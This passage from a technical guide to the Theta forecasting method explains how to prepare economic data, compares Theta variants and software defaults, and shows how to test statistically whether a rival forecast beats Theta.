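| Steady growth, such as real GDP or the price level | Random walk with full drift, or an autoregression in growth | Random walk with full drift | Theta, in case growth has slowed |
| Growth that changes often, or a short annual history | Theta | Theta | Random walk with full drift |
| Return to a mean, such as unemployment or output growth | Autoregression | Autoregression | Random walk, in case the mean has shifted |
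| Noisy series without a lasting trend, such as inflation | IMA(1,1) without drift | IMA(1,1) without drift | Random walk and an autoregression |
| Exchange rates and other asset prices, including their monthly averages | Latest daily value | Latest daily value | Theta on end-of-period values |
| Averages with no end-of-period values available | IMA(1,1), with drift if the series grows | The same; a random walk with the same drift is nearly as good | Theta |
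| Large mixed collection, such as product sales | Average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta | The same average | Theta or Comb, and Naive2 |

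## Preparing economic data and choosing a version

Two people can publish different "Theta forecasts" of GDP because they prepared the data differently or used different versions of the method. For forecasts one or two periods ahead, the preparation can matter more than the version.

### Levels, logarithms or growth rates

Theta extends a trend, so it should be applied to the level of a series or its logarithm. Economists usually discuss growth, so the forecasts then need converting to growth rates. In the six-observation example (100, 102, 101, 104, 105, 107), with α at 0.5, the forecasts were 106.70 and 107.37. From the last value of 107, they imply growth of −0.3 percent and then +0.6 percent, in a series that had grown by an average of 1.4 percent a period.

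The predicted fall comes from the lag in smoothing. With the best-fitting α of 0.73, Theta forecasts growth of 0.2 percent for the next period. Anyone using Theta to judge growth forecasts should first work out the growth rate it implies, because a benchmark that predicts a fall in a steadily rising series is too easy to beat.

Running Theta on the growth rates with the same α gives a very different forecast of 1.8 percent growth. SES now carries recent growth forward in full, and the method halves the trend in the growth rate instead of the trend in the level. Here, the trend in the growth rate is just noise in five observations, yet it makes forecast growth rise by 0.09 percentage points every period, reaching 3.5 percent by the twentieth. Growth rates can also be zero or negative, which makes multiplicative seasonal adjustment meaningless.

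Logarithms suit series that grow by a roughly constant percentage, such as GDP or a price level. Castle and colleagues replace the estimated Box–Cox transformation with a simple rule. They take logarithms if every value is above 1 and

G × (standard deviation of log changes) < 1.3 × (standard deviation of changes)

where G is the geometric mean of the series. The rule asks which scale makes the changes steadier, and the factor of 1.3, which they chose for its forecasting performance, tilts the answer towards logarithms. It selected levels for only about 3 percent of M4's yearly series and 2 percent of the quarterly and monthly ones. In the six-observation example the two standard deviations are 1.53 (after multiplying by G) and 1.52, so the rule picks logarithms only because of the 1.3. The choice hardly matters over such a short span, since Theta on logarithms forecasts 106.71 and 107.41.

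Unemployment, interest rates and inflation are already percentages and can come close to zero, so they are usually better left as they are.

Converting a log forecast back with the exponential function gives the median outcome, which is slightly below the mean. The gap is about half the variance of the forecast error. For quarterly shocks of 1 percent, the gap is 0.005 percent, which is too small to need correcting, but for an oil price with shocks of 10 percent it is 0.5 percent.

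### Seasonality

Official statistics on output, employment and prices often come seasonally adjusted and need no further adjustment, but software may adjust them again. The standard test for seasonality is based on the autocorrelation at a lag of one year, which is high in a persistent series, as are the autocorrelations at other lags. Suppose 80 quarters of adjusted GDP have autocorrelations of 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 at lags of one to four quarters. The test's threshold is 0.45, so the software would classify the series as seasonal because its four-quarter autocorrelation is 0.81.

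Fiorucci and colleagues concede in a footnote that the test arguably works badly on series with unit roots. Castle and colleagues found that it detected far too much seasonality in M4's daily series when they ran it assuming a five-day cycle, which those series do not have. They correct for this by testing the changes in the logarithm of the series, which removes most of the persistence. In the GDP example, the threshold would drop to about 0.19, but the autocorrelation at four quarters should be close to zero. If this test finds a seasonal pattern, the forecaster adjusts the level of the series as usual.

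The worked example *The theta model*, from statsmodels, forecasts US housing starts from a series that the Census Bureau has already seasonally adjusted, but the function still estimates a seasonal pattern, with effects between −0.7 and +1.0 percent. This pattern alone raises the forecast by 1.3 percent between October and November.

Seasonally adjusting data that do not need it makes forecasts slightly worse. If 20 years of quarterly data follow a random walk with shocks of 1 percent, errors in the estimated seasonal factors add about 0.2 percentage points of noise to a one-quarter forecast and raise its RMSE by about 2 percent. This increase is as large as many of the differences in accuracy between versions of Theta.

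Seasonal adjustment of data already in logarithms should be additive when the seasonal swing is proportional to the level, because such a swing is a constant amount in logarithms. The housing example uses additive adjustment, but its companion example on consumer spending leaves the multiplicative default in place. Hyndman's R function also adjusts multiplicatively whenever the user asks for a log transformation, because it transforms the data before adjusting them. With multiplicative factors on logarithms, a 10 percent seasonal swing at a level of 100 becomes a 13 percent swing at 400, and changing the units of measurement changes the forecast. Adjusting first and taking logarithms afterwards avoids both problems.

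### Revisions

A benchmark should use the figures that were public on the forecast date. Suppose the statistical office first published the last value in the example as 106 and revised it to 107 a year later. With α at 0.5, the Theta forecast is 106.06 from the original data and 106.70 from the revised data. An evaluator who runs Theta on today's database gets a forecast 0.64 points higher because it uses a revision that the forecaster did not have. Archives of past releases, such as ALFRED at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, provide the original figures for many American series.

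Seasonal adjustment causes revisions of its own. Castle and colleagues describe the Census Bureau's X-12 program, which extends a series with forecasts and then applies moving averages. As actual values replace those forecasts, the adjusted figures for recent months change, even if the raw data for those months do not.

Statistical offices also change base years, so an index that stood at 107 in one release may stand at 98 in the next. Forecast levels from one release then can't be compared with outcomes from the other, but growth rates can. Dividing the Theta forecast by the last value in the release it was made from gives the forecast growth, which can be compared with growth over the same period in the release chosen for the outcome. Whether to use the first published outcome or a later one is a matter of judgement, but the choice must be the same for every method.

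### Sample length and breaks

Because standard Theta fits its line to the whole sample, growth from decades ago can distort B. Using a shorter sample can improve or worsen the forecast, depending on how growth has changed. If growth slowed from 1 percent a quarter to 0.5 percent halfway through 40 years, Theta projects 0.375 percent a quarter from the whole sample and 0.25 percent from the last 20 years. The whole-sample projection is closer to current growth because the faster early growth partly offsets Theta's halving of the slope. If growth rose from 0.5 to 1 percent, the shorter sample would be better, projecting 0.5 percent instead of 0.375.

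One-off shifts in the level are simpler to handle. A 10 percent drop halfway through 80 quarters, perhaps because of a change in definition, lowers the fitted slope B from 0.5 percent a quarter to 0.31, even if growth never changed. Starting the sample after the break or splicing the two parts corrects the slope. This correction matters most when α is low, because the slope adds roughly B/(2α) to the one-step forecast.

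In Castle and colleagues' simulation of annual series, using only the last 40 of 250 observations cut Theta's sMAPE from 28.2 to 17.1 percent, but its MASE only from 25.7 to 23.3. THIMA.log's sMAPE fell by a similar proportion, but its MASE did not fall. For M4, they capped yearly, quarterly and monthly series at 40 years, which is also a reasonable default for economic data. Researchers should not choose the window by checking which one makes the benchmark look worst.

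### Estimating how much of the trend to keep

The optimised Theta model of Fiorucci and colleagues keeps the straight line but lets the data choose θ for the other theta line:

forecast = (1 − 1/θ) × straight line + (1/θ) × SES forecast of the θ line

The program searches for the values of θ, α and the starting level that minimise squared one-step errors. Since θ can be any number from 1 upwards, the forecast can include anywhere from none of the trend to nearly all of it.

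Their dynamic optimised version also refits the straight line at every date, using only the data up to then. This makes the errors used to choose θ more like real forecast errors. For forecasts two or more steps ahead, the program adds its earlier forecasts to the data and refits the line. With θ at 2 and α at 0.5, the example's one-step forecast is still 106.70. Adding that value to the series lowers the line's slope from 1.34 to 1.22, so the two-step forecast is 107.24 instead of 107.37.

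On M3, dynamic optimised Theta had an overall sMAPE of 12.90 percent and a MASE of 1.12, compared with 13.05 and 1.16 for standard Theta. The optimised version without refitting did worse than standard Theta by sMAPE (13.21) but better by MASE (1.14). The table adds Castle and colleagues' results for Theta and THIMA in logarithms. Their run of standard Theta came within 0.1 points of Fiorucci and colleagues' sMAPE at each frequency shown, so the rows are comparable.

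| M3 series | sMAPE (%), yearly | sMAPE (%), quarterly | sMAPE (%), monthly | MASE, yearly | MASE, quarterly | MASE, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Theta | 16.74 | 9.23 | 13.83 | 2.77 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| Optimised | 16.60 | 9.14 | 14.11 | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Dynamic optimised | 15.94 | 9.28 | 13.74 | 2.59 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Theta in logarithms | 16.00 | 9.15 | 13.57 | 2.68 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
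| THIMA in logarithms | 16.10 | 9.19 | 13.75 | 2.68 | 1.11 | 0.86 |

The gains are mostly on yearly data. On quarterly series all five methods are within 1.5 percent of each other by sMAPE.

To find the source of the improvement, Fiorucci and colleagues compared the dynamic version with θ estimated and with θ fixed at 2. Estimating θ lowered the MASE by 10.2 percent on yearly series with a trend and raised it by 0.6 percent on yearly series without one. In 42 percent of all series, the estimated θ was above 2, which keeps more than half the trend, and the average gain in those series was 7.6 percent. There was no gain in the other 58 percent. This is fairly direct evidence that halving the trend is too severe for a large minority of series.

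The choice of θ has little effect on a forecast one quarter ahead. If output grows by 0.5 percent a quarter and α is 1, raising θ from 2 to 3 adds 0.08 percentage points to the forecast. Estimating θ can also reduce accuracy on short samples, as it did in the human-development study, where each window had 15 observations. Nor does it help when the seasonal pattern changes. Ebrahim and colleagues found that dynamic optimised Theta failed on their series with drifting seasonality, as standard Theta did, because both use fixed seasonal factors.

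### THIMA

THIMA replaces the fitted line with the average change, τ, and SES with a moving-average correction:

forecast = last value + h × τ/2 + m × last error

The forecaster subtracts τ/2 from each change in the series, then uses least squares on the remainders to estimate m, keeping it between −0.95 and 0.95. In the six-observation example, τ is 1.4 and the best m is about −0.29, which gives forecasts of 107.25 and 107.95. Standard Theta at its best α gives 107.24 and 107.91.

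Since m can be positive, THIMA can continue recent momentum, which makes it attractive for quarterly or monthly averages. But its drift is more sensitive to an unusual first or last value, because the average change depends only on those two. A 10 percent fall in the last of 80 quarters lowers τ by 0.13 points but lowers the slope of a fitted line by only 0.01.

Castle and colleagues could not tell whether Theta or THIMA forecasts better in logarithms. When they dropped the last observation of each M3 series and repeated the test, THIMA became more accurate than Theta on yearly data, with an error of 15.61 percent compared with 15.91 percent for Theta.

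### The generalised and structural methods

Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Generalizing the Theta method for automatic forecasting*, widened the method in three ways. They allow exponential as well as straight trends, an adjustable slope, and a multiplicative form:

θ line = Y^θ × L^(1 − θ)

forecast = (SES forecast of the θ line)^(1/θ) × L^(1 − 1/θ)

where Y is the series and L the fitted trend. They report that the result was more accurate than classic Theta on the series of the M, M3 and M4 competitions. The code, *AutoTheta*, picks a model for each series by simple validation criteria. A copy in *The R codes*, the replication file for the structural Theta article, tries three models for a non-seasonal series and five for a seasonal one, lets θ vary from 1 to 3, and keeps the model with the smallest average error on past data.

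The structural Theta of Sbrana and Silvestrini, which appeared in a journal in 2025, separates temporary noise from permanent shocks:

value = level + noise

level = previous level + drift + shock

The program uses maximum likelihood to estimate the drift and q, the ratio of the shock variance to the noise variance. Together they determine the forecast, and q implies a smoothing parameter of α = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2. The model is SES with an estimated drift, and it does not halve a trend.

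*The R codes* gives scores for M4's yearly series, to which the table adds Castle and colleagues' figure for THIMA.

| M4 yearly series | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Theta | 14.60 | 3.38 |
| Generalised Theta | 13.80 | 3.18 |
| Dynamic optimised Theta | 13.68 | 3.08 |
| THIMA in logarithms | 13.55 | 3.05 |
| Structural Theta | 13.51 | 3.05 |

Sbrana and Silvestrini's claim to have beaten all other variants is too broad. Their code compares structural Theta with the standard, generalised and dynamic optimised versions, but not with Box–Cox Theta or with THIMA, which practically ties with structural Theta. Structural Theta improved on standard Theta by 7.5 percent on sMAPE and 9.7 percent on MASE, about the same as a Box–Cox transformation alone had achieved in the sktime re-run of M4. Taking logarithms therefore gives most of the improvement that these newer methods achieve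 on annual data.

*The R codes* also gives a little evidence on short horizons. It compares one-step-ahead forecasts on 10,000 artificial series with a steady upward trend, a pattern that suits Theta. Structural Theta's scaled root mean squared error was 0.716, compared with 0.728 for ETS and 0.729 for ARIMA, an improvement of less than 2 percent.

The code forces the drift to be zero or positive, so it cannot project a continuing decline in a series such as manufacturing employment. It also adjusts for seasonality, without testing for it, whenever the user sets a frequency other than 1, so officially adjusted quarterly data should be entered with a frequency of 1. The stand-alone version, *The R code*, stops with an error if the user requests a single step, because of how its loop counts. Requesting two steps and ignoring the second avoids the error.

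For a quarterly or monthly economic series, standard Theta applied to the logarithms is enough, since more elaborate versions have shown little or no advantage. For annual series with a strong trend and at least 25 or 30 observations, dynamic optimised Theta is a harder benchmark to beat. That minimum is a guess, based on the poor results with 15 observations.

### Software defaults

The main R and Python functions differ most in how they treat seasonality.

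| Function (package) | Version it runs | Seasonal period | Seasonal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| thetaf (forecast, R) | Standard | The series' declared frequency | Multiplicative, after a test |
| THETA (fable, R) | Standard | Optional setting | Multiplicative, after a test; additive on request |
| stheta, stm, otm, dotm (forecTheta, R) | Standard (first two), optimised, dynamic optimised | The series' declared frequency | Multiplicative, after a test; additive on request |
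| ThetaModel (statsmodels, Python) | Standard; user can change θ | From the dates, or set by the user | After a test; multiplicative if all values are positive |
| ThetaForecaster (sktime, Python) | Standard | 1 | None until the user sets a period |
| FourTheta (Darts, Python) | θ = 2, with other trends and forms on request | Inferred if not set | Depends on the chosen mode |
| AutoTheta (statsforecast, Python) | Best of four | 1 in ETNA's wrapper | None until the user sets a period |

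With officially adjusted data, the user should switch off the method's own seasonal adjustment by setting deseasonalize=False in statsmodels or s_test=FALSE in forecTheta. Hyndman's thetaf has no such switch, but it skips the seasonality test if the series is declared with frequency 1. Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild explain in the documentation of fable that multiplicative adjustment is the default because the original method always used it.

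Some Python packages can leave seasonal data unadjusted by default. sktime's *ThetaForecaster* turns seasonal adjustment on but sets the seasonal period to 1, so it doesn't adjust a monthly series unless the user changes the period to 12. ETNA's *StatsForecastAutoThetaModel* has the same default, while Darts infers a period if the user gives none.

Both statsmodels and forecTheta can difference a series before testing it for seasonality. In statsmodels the option is difference=True. forecTheta has an option to difference the series only if a separate test finds a unit root. Fiorucci and Louzada's manual spells this option "uni_root" for the forecasting functions but "unit_root" on the page for the underlying test, *seasonal_test*, so it is worth checking that the option has taken effect.

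The seasonality test in the statsmodels function leaves out the factor of 2 in the standard formula. This lowers the threshold from 0.37 to 0.32 in the earlier example with 40 quarters, so the function finds seasonality more often than R does. The line "Deseasonalized: True" in its summary shows the user's setting, not the test result. The function's prediction intervals use a variance of [1 + (h − 1)(1 + (1 − α)²)] × σ², but the model implies [1 + (h − 1)α²] × σ². At α = 0.5, this makes the two-step interval a third too wide. By default, the function estimates σ² from the unadjusted series, so seasonal swings widen the intervals further.

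"AutoTheta" refers to two different methods, so a score reported under that name is hard to interpret unless the package is also named. One is the generalised method of Spiliotis and colleagues. The other, in Nixtla's statsforecast, fits the standard and optimised models, each with a fixed and a dynamic line, and keeps the version with the lowest mean squared error.

### What to report

Petropoulos, in *Reflections from the Next Generation of Forecasters*, lists the ad hoc decisions behind the M3 version of Theta, including the type of seasonal adjustment, the number of theta lines and their coefficients. Software now makes many of these decisions without reporting them, so "we used the Theta method" doesn't tell readers how a forecast was made. Zaborowski and colleagues are more specific, naming the R function, the lag at which it tests for seasonality, the type of adjustment and the forecast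 formula.

For an economic series, the description should also cover the data: the release date, the sample, the transformation and whether the statistical office had already adjusted the figures. An adequate statement could be as short as this:

> We applied the standard Theta method (θ = 2) to the logarithm of real GDP, seasonally adjusted by the statistical office, as published on 15 November 2026. The sample runs from the fourth quarter of 1986 to the third quarter of 2026. We used the `stm` function in forecTheta 3.0 with `s_test=FALSE` and `lambda=0`, and left the other settings at their defaults. The estimated α is 0.97. Growth forecasts are relative to the last value in the same release.

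The estimated α is worth reporting because it shows whether the benchmark is close to a random walk with half the drift, as it is here, or smooths the data heavily. Publishing the forecasts and input data as well lets others trace a discrepancy without guessing which setting caused it.

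## Testing whether a forecast beats Theta

A forecaster whose error is 5 percent below Theta's may have a better method or may have been lucky in the quarters tested. A significance test helps distinguish skill from luck, but only if the comparison was fair. Even then, a single economic series is seldom long enough to give a clear answer.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Before computing any errors, write down the version of Theta and its settings, the horizons, the measure of error and the test period.
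2. At each forecast date, run both methods on the same data, as published at the time.
3. Score both against the same outcomes, and keep the dates, forecasts and outcomes in one table.
4. Report the relative RMSE for one step and for two steps separately.
5. At each horizon, test whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.
6. Repeat the calculation without the most influential quarters.

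Averaging the two horizons can hide opposite results. A model that uses this month's business surveys might beat Theta one quarter ahead and lose to it two quarters ahead, when the surveys are out of date.

Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* that a longer test period gives more evidence about accuracy but leaves less data for the first estimates. They found little guidance in the literature on how long it should be. In published studies, the ratio of test to estimation observations ranged from 0.05 to 10, and equal splits were fairly common. Some researchers use two test periods, such as 1977–89 and 1990–2003, to see whether an advantage lasted.

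### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the standard test. It works with almost any measure of error, and it allows the two forecasts' errors to be biased, non-normal and correlated with each other. With squared errors, the evaluator computes a loss difference for each period:

d = (Theta's error)² − (rival's error)²

A positive d means that the rival was closer. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, d averages zero in the long run. The test compares its actual average with the amount of variation that chance would produce. With T forecasts,

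DM = average of d ÷ √(V / T)

For one-step forecasts, V is the variance of d. In a large sample, a DM above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Small samples produce too many false alarms with this rule. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiply the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

where h is the horizon, and compare the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. At one step the factor is √[(T − 1)/T], and the corrected statistic is the ordinary t statistic for whether d averages zero, so a spreadsheet can compute it.

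The correction works well for one-step-ahead forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and tested them at the 10 percent level. With samples of 8 to 64 forecasts, the corrected test wrongly found a difference in 8.5 to 10.3 percent of cases.

### An example with 40 quarters

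Suppose a rival's RMSE over 40 quarters is 5 percent below Theta's. Its mean squared error is then 0.95² = 0.9025 times Theta's, or 9.75 percent lower. If the standard deviation of d is 0.6 times Theta's mean squared error, the statistic is

DM = 0.0975 ÷ (0.6 / √40) = 1.03

The small-sample correction lowers the test statistic to 1.01, below the critical value of 2.02 from the t distribution. Equally accurate forecasts would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten.

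The 95 percent confidence interval for the rival's mean squared error runs from 29 percent below Theta's to 10 percent above it. This corresponds to a root mean squared error between 16 percent lower and 5 percent higher than Theta's.

To reach 1.96 with the same average and standard deviation, the evaluator would need

(1.96 × 0.6 / 0.0975)² ≈ 146 quarters

or more than 36 years of test forecasts. Even that gives only an even chance of a significant result if the rival's true advantage is 5 percent, because the measured advantage will fall short of the true one about half the time. An 80 percent chance takes about 297 quarters.

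These numbers depend heavily on how similar the two forecasts are. If both sets of errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the correlation between them determines the standard deviation of d. The table keeps the 5 percent advantage in RMSE and varies the correlation.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of d ÷ Theta's mean squared error | DM with 40 quarters | Quarters needed to reach 1.96 |
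|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.54 | 533 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 285 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.05 | 37 |

Two forecasts of the same quarter miss most of the same shocks, so their errors are usually highly correlated. A small change to Theta, such as a different drift, keeps that correlation especially high, so its gain can be significant over 40 quarters when the same gain from a quite different model would not be. Failing to beat Theta significantly in a sample of this size is weak evidence that a model has no advantage.

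### Two steps ahead

Successive two-step forecast errors overlap. A forecast made in the first quarter for the third misses the shocks of the second and third quarters, and one made in the second quarter for the fourth misses those of the third and fourth. A third-quarter shock affects both errors, so successive values of d tend to be correlated and 40 forecasts contain less information than 40 independent ones.

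The test allows for this by adding twice the covariance between successive values of d to the variance:

V = variance of d + 2 × covariance of d with its previous value

With the same first forecast date, a test period of 40 quarters gives 39 two-step forecasts. Suppose the rival's advantage and the standard deviation of d are as before, and successive values of d have a correlation of 0.25, as they would if errors were normally distributed and every shock were permanent. V is then 1.5 times the ordinary variance of d, and DM is 0.83, or 0.80 after the small-sample correction. Ignoring the overlap between forecasts would give a DM of 1.01.

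The estimate of V can be negative in a small sample, and the statistic then cannot be computed. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, this happened in up to 7 percent of two-step samples with 8 forecasts, but in about 0.1 percent or fewer with 32. The corrected test also gave somewhat too many false alarms at two steps, up to 12 percent with 32 forecasts when the target was 10.

For horizons beyond one step, they prefer a version by Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*. It estimates V from the slowest fluctuations in d and uses a stricter critical value, 2.45 for 39 forecasts at the usual setting. With 32 two-step forecasts, its false-alarm rate was close to 10 percent, but it was slightly less likely to detect a real difference. Either version is reasonable with about 40 forecasts, but Coroneo and Iacone's is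 safer with fewer than 20.

Loss differences can be correlated over time even for one-step-ahead forecasts. If growth picks up for several years, Theta's half trend will be too low quarter after quarter, and a rival that adapts will be more accurate for many quarters in a row. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that such persistence first makes real differences in accuracy harder to detect and then, past a certain point, leads the test to find differences that don't exist. In their example, an autoregression forecast euro-area inflation more accurately at short horizons than a constant 2 percent did, but the test found no significant difference. It can therefore be harder to show a significant improvement over a poor benchmark than over a good one. Plotting the loss difference d over time is a simple check for persistence, and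 Coroneo and Iacone suggest a unit-root test as a more formal one.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the standard test rejects too rarely when one forecast is better at first and the other is better later, because it treats the shift in average d as noise.

### When the rival contains Theta

Two models are nested if the larger one becomes the smaller when some of its coefficients take particular values. A model that adds c times a survey index to the Theta forecast, with c estimated from past data, is nested with Theta because setting c = 0 gives the Theta forecast. A version of Theta that estimates θ is also nested with the standard method, which sets θ = 2. Autoregressions and panels of professional forecasters are not nested with Theta.

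If the survey index is useless, the true value of c is zero and the two models are identical. The rival's errors then differ from Theta's only because of noise in the estimate of c, which makes the rival less accurate on average. As the samples grow, both the average of d and its variance shrink towards zero, so the usual critical values no longer apply.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove the expected penalty from the larger model's error. For each period the evaluator computes

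f = (Theta's error)² − [(rival's error)² − (Theta's forecast − rival's forecast)²]

and tests whether f averages more than zero. The test is one-sided, with critical values of 1.282 at the 10 percent level and 1.645 at 5 percent. In 48 sets of one-step simulations, the adjusted test gave false alarms in a median of about 8 percent of cases when the target was 10. The unadjusted test gave them in less than 1 percent, so it would miss many useful predictors. Clark and West derived their method for regression models, so it is only an approximation when the smaller model is Theta.

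A significant result on the adjusted test, however, would mean that the survey index contains useful information, not that the rival's forecasts beat Theta's. Suppose Theta's mean squared error is 1.00, the rival's is 1.02, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.08. The rival's adjusted figure is 0.94, so f averages 0.06 in its favour, even though its forecasts were less accurate. A contributor to Estima's *DMARIANO*, a help page for econometric software, advises choosing the test according to what one wants to know.

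Someone deciding which forecast to use needs the unadjusted errors. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test can compare these if the rival model's coefficients are re-estimated on a window of fixed length, because the comparison then still includes estimation noise. For non-nested models, estimation usually matters little. Harvey and colleagues found almost the same false-alarm rates when the forecasts came from regressions on 40 or 80 observations as when they simulated the errors directly.

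### A few extreme quarters

A single enormous error can decide which forecast has the lower RMSE and also prevent the difference from being significant. If one quarter's loss difference, D, dwarfs all the others, the average of d is about D/T and its standard deviation is about D/√T. The statistic is then

√T × (D/T) ÷ (D/√T) = 1

however large D is. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this result and illustrate it with professional forecasts of American GDP in current dollars. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than a benchmark of no growth when the sample left out the pandemic, but not when it included it. A statistic close to 1 can therefore come from a modest advantage in many quarters, as in the 40-quarter example, or from a single quarter.

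In *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*, Siliverstovs compared forecasts of euro-area GDP growth from a model that uses monthly indicators with forecasts based on the historical average. From 2006 to 2019, the model's mean squared error was 61 percent lower, but the whole advantage came from recessions.

| Mean squared error | Historical average | Indicator model | Difference |
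|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 0.066 | 0.088 | +33% |
| Recessions, 2006–2019 | 2.146 | 0.577 | −73% |
| Recessions, including 2020 | 24.482 | 9.030 | −63% |

These figures imply that recessions made up only about 11 of the 56 quarters before 2020. The model also had an information advantage, because Siliverstovs ran it after each quarter had ended, when several monthly figures for that quarter were already out.

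Siliverstovs recommends reporting results for expansions and recessions separately, while Iacone and colleagues would exclude short periods of extreme instability from the evaluation. Excluding these periods makes the test usable, but it also denies a forecaster who anticipated a crash the credit they deserve. The most informative report gives the results with and without the extreme quarters and lists the error in each of those quarters.

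The rule for leaving out quarters needs care when forecasts are made two quarters ahead. Euro-area GDP fell by about 12 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about as much in the third. With α near 1, a Theta forecast made in the first quarter for the third would have missed by only about 1 percent, because the fall and the rebound nearly cancelled out. A forecast made in the second quarter for the fourth would have missed by roughly 12 percent. Dropping only the forecasts for the second and third quarters would leave this error in the sample.

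### A badly implemented benchmark

A significance test cannot detect a fault in the benchmark. If needless seasonal adjustment has raised Theta's RMSE by 2 percent, a rival that appears to be 5 percent better is only about 3 percent better. Correct code should give forecasts of 106.70 and 107.37 for the six-observation series from earlier, with α fixed at 0.5 and smoothing started at the first value of the θ = 2 line. Averaging Theta's errors by season is another useful check. If they are consistently positive in one quarter and negative in another, the seasonal settings are probably wrong.

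If Theta starts from older data than its rival, the rival tends to show a large advantage at the first horizon that shrinks at later ones. Suppose all shocks are permanent, drift is negligible and Theta's data end one quarter earlier. Theta's error then contains two shocks instead of one when forecasting one quarter ahead, and three instead of two when forecasting two quarters ahead. A rival with no more skill than Theta would have an RMSE 29 percent lower at one quarter ahead and 18 percent lower at two. Useful short-term information may also produce a large advantage that shrinks this quickly, so the evaluator should compare the latest observation that each method used.

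Including a plain random walk is another useful check. If Theta is less accurate than the random walk on a series that has grown steadily, the code or the data probably contains a mistake.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

The choice of error measure can change which forecast ranks higher. Suppose Theta misses by 0.8 points in each of ten quarters, while a rival misses by 0.4 points in nine quarters and by 3 points in the tenth. The rival's mean absolute error is 0.66, which is 18 percent lower than Theta's, but its root mean squared error is 1.02, which is 28 percent higher. The right measure to report depends on how much large errors matter, and the forecaster should choose it before seeing the results.

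Some measures also fail on ordinary data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* tried many measures on three real series, and only the MASE gave usable values for all three. Measures that divide by the random walk's error failed when consecutive observations were equal, as often happens with an unemployment rate published to one decimal place. An evaluator who discovers this midway has to change measures after seeing some of the results.

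Choosing among measures, horizons and test periods also makes a lucky result more likely. Three measures, two horizons and two periods make 12 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 46 percent. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Readers should be suspicious of a report that gives only one measure or changes measure between horizons.

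Testing several rivals also makes it more likely that one will beat the benchmark by luck. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) compares four machine-learning models of Canadian inflation and unemployment with whichever of two traditional models did better at each horizon. The stronger benchmark is harder to beat, but with four tests at each horizon, a model could still win by chance. *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison* describes a joint test for three or more forecasts, although it rejects too often in moderate-sized samples, even after a partial correction.

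### Dropping one observation

In the one-year-ahead tests by Castle and colleagues, both the rankings and the general level of the errors changed across the 12 forecast dates. In M3, errors were lower in the middle of the 12 dates than at either end, while in M4 the pattern was closer to the reverse. The competitions cut off their data in the middle of this range, so M3's cutoff fell at a relatively easy time to forecast and M4's at a relatively hard one.

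In six-year forecasts for M3, removing just the last year of data from every series moved THIMA ahead of Theta in logarithms and made standard Theta less accurate.

| sMAPE (%), yearly M3 series | Full series | Last observation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Theta in logarithms | 16.00 | 15.91 |
| THIMA in logarithms | 16.10 | 15.61 |
| Standard Theta | 16.72 | 17.07 |

THIMA's advantage over standard Theta grew from 4 percent to 9 percent. Both methods in logarithms beat standard Theta each time, so that finding is more reliable than the ranking of the top two.

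The results were unstable even with hundreds of series, probably because many of the series went through the same booms and recessions. Castle and colleagues found much more stable results when they repeated the six-year exercise on their artificial series, whose shocks were independent. For the same reason, a test that treats M3's 645 yearly series as independent will overstate the evidence.

With a single series, the evaluator can leave out each quarter in turn and recompute the relative RMSE. In the 40-quarter example, suppose that in one quarter Theta's error was 2.5 times Theta's RMSE and the rival's error was 1.8 times Theta's RMSE. That quarter would account for about three-quarters of the rival's total gain. Without it, the rival's advantage in RMSE would drop from 5 percent to 1.3 percent, and the statistic would drop from 1.03 to 0.37. A report that gives the 5 percent figure should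 name that quarter and give the results with and without it.
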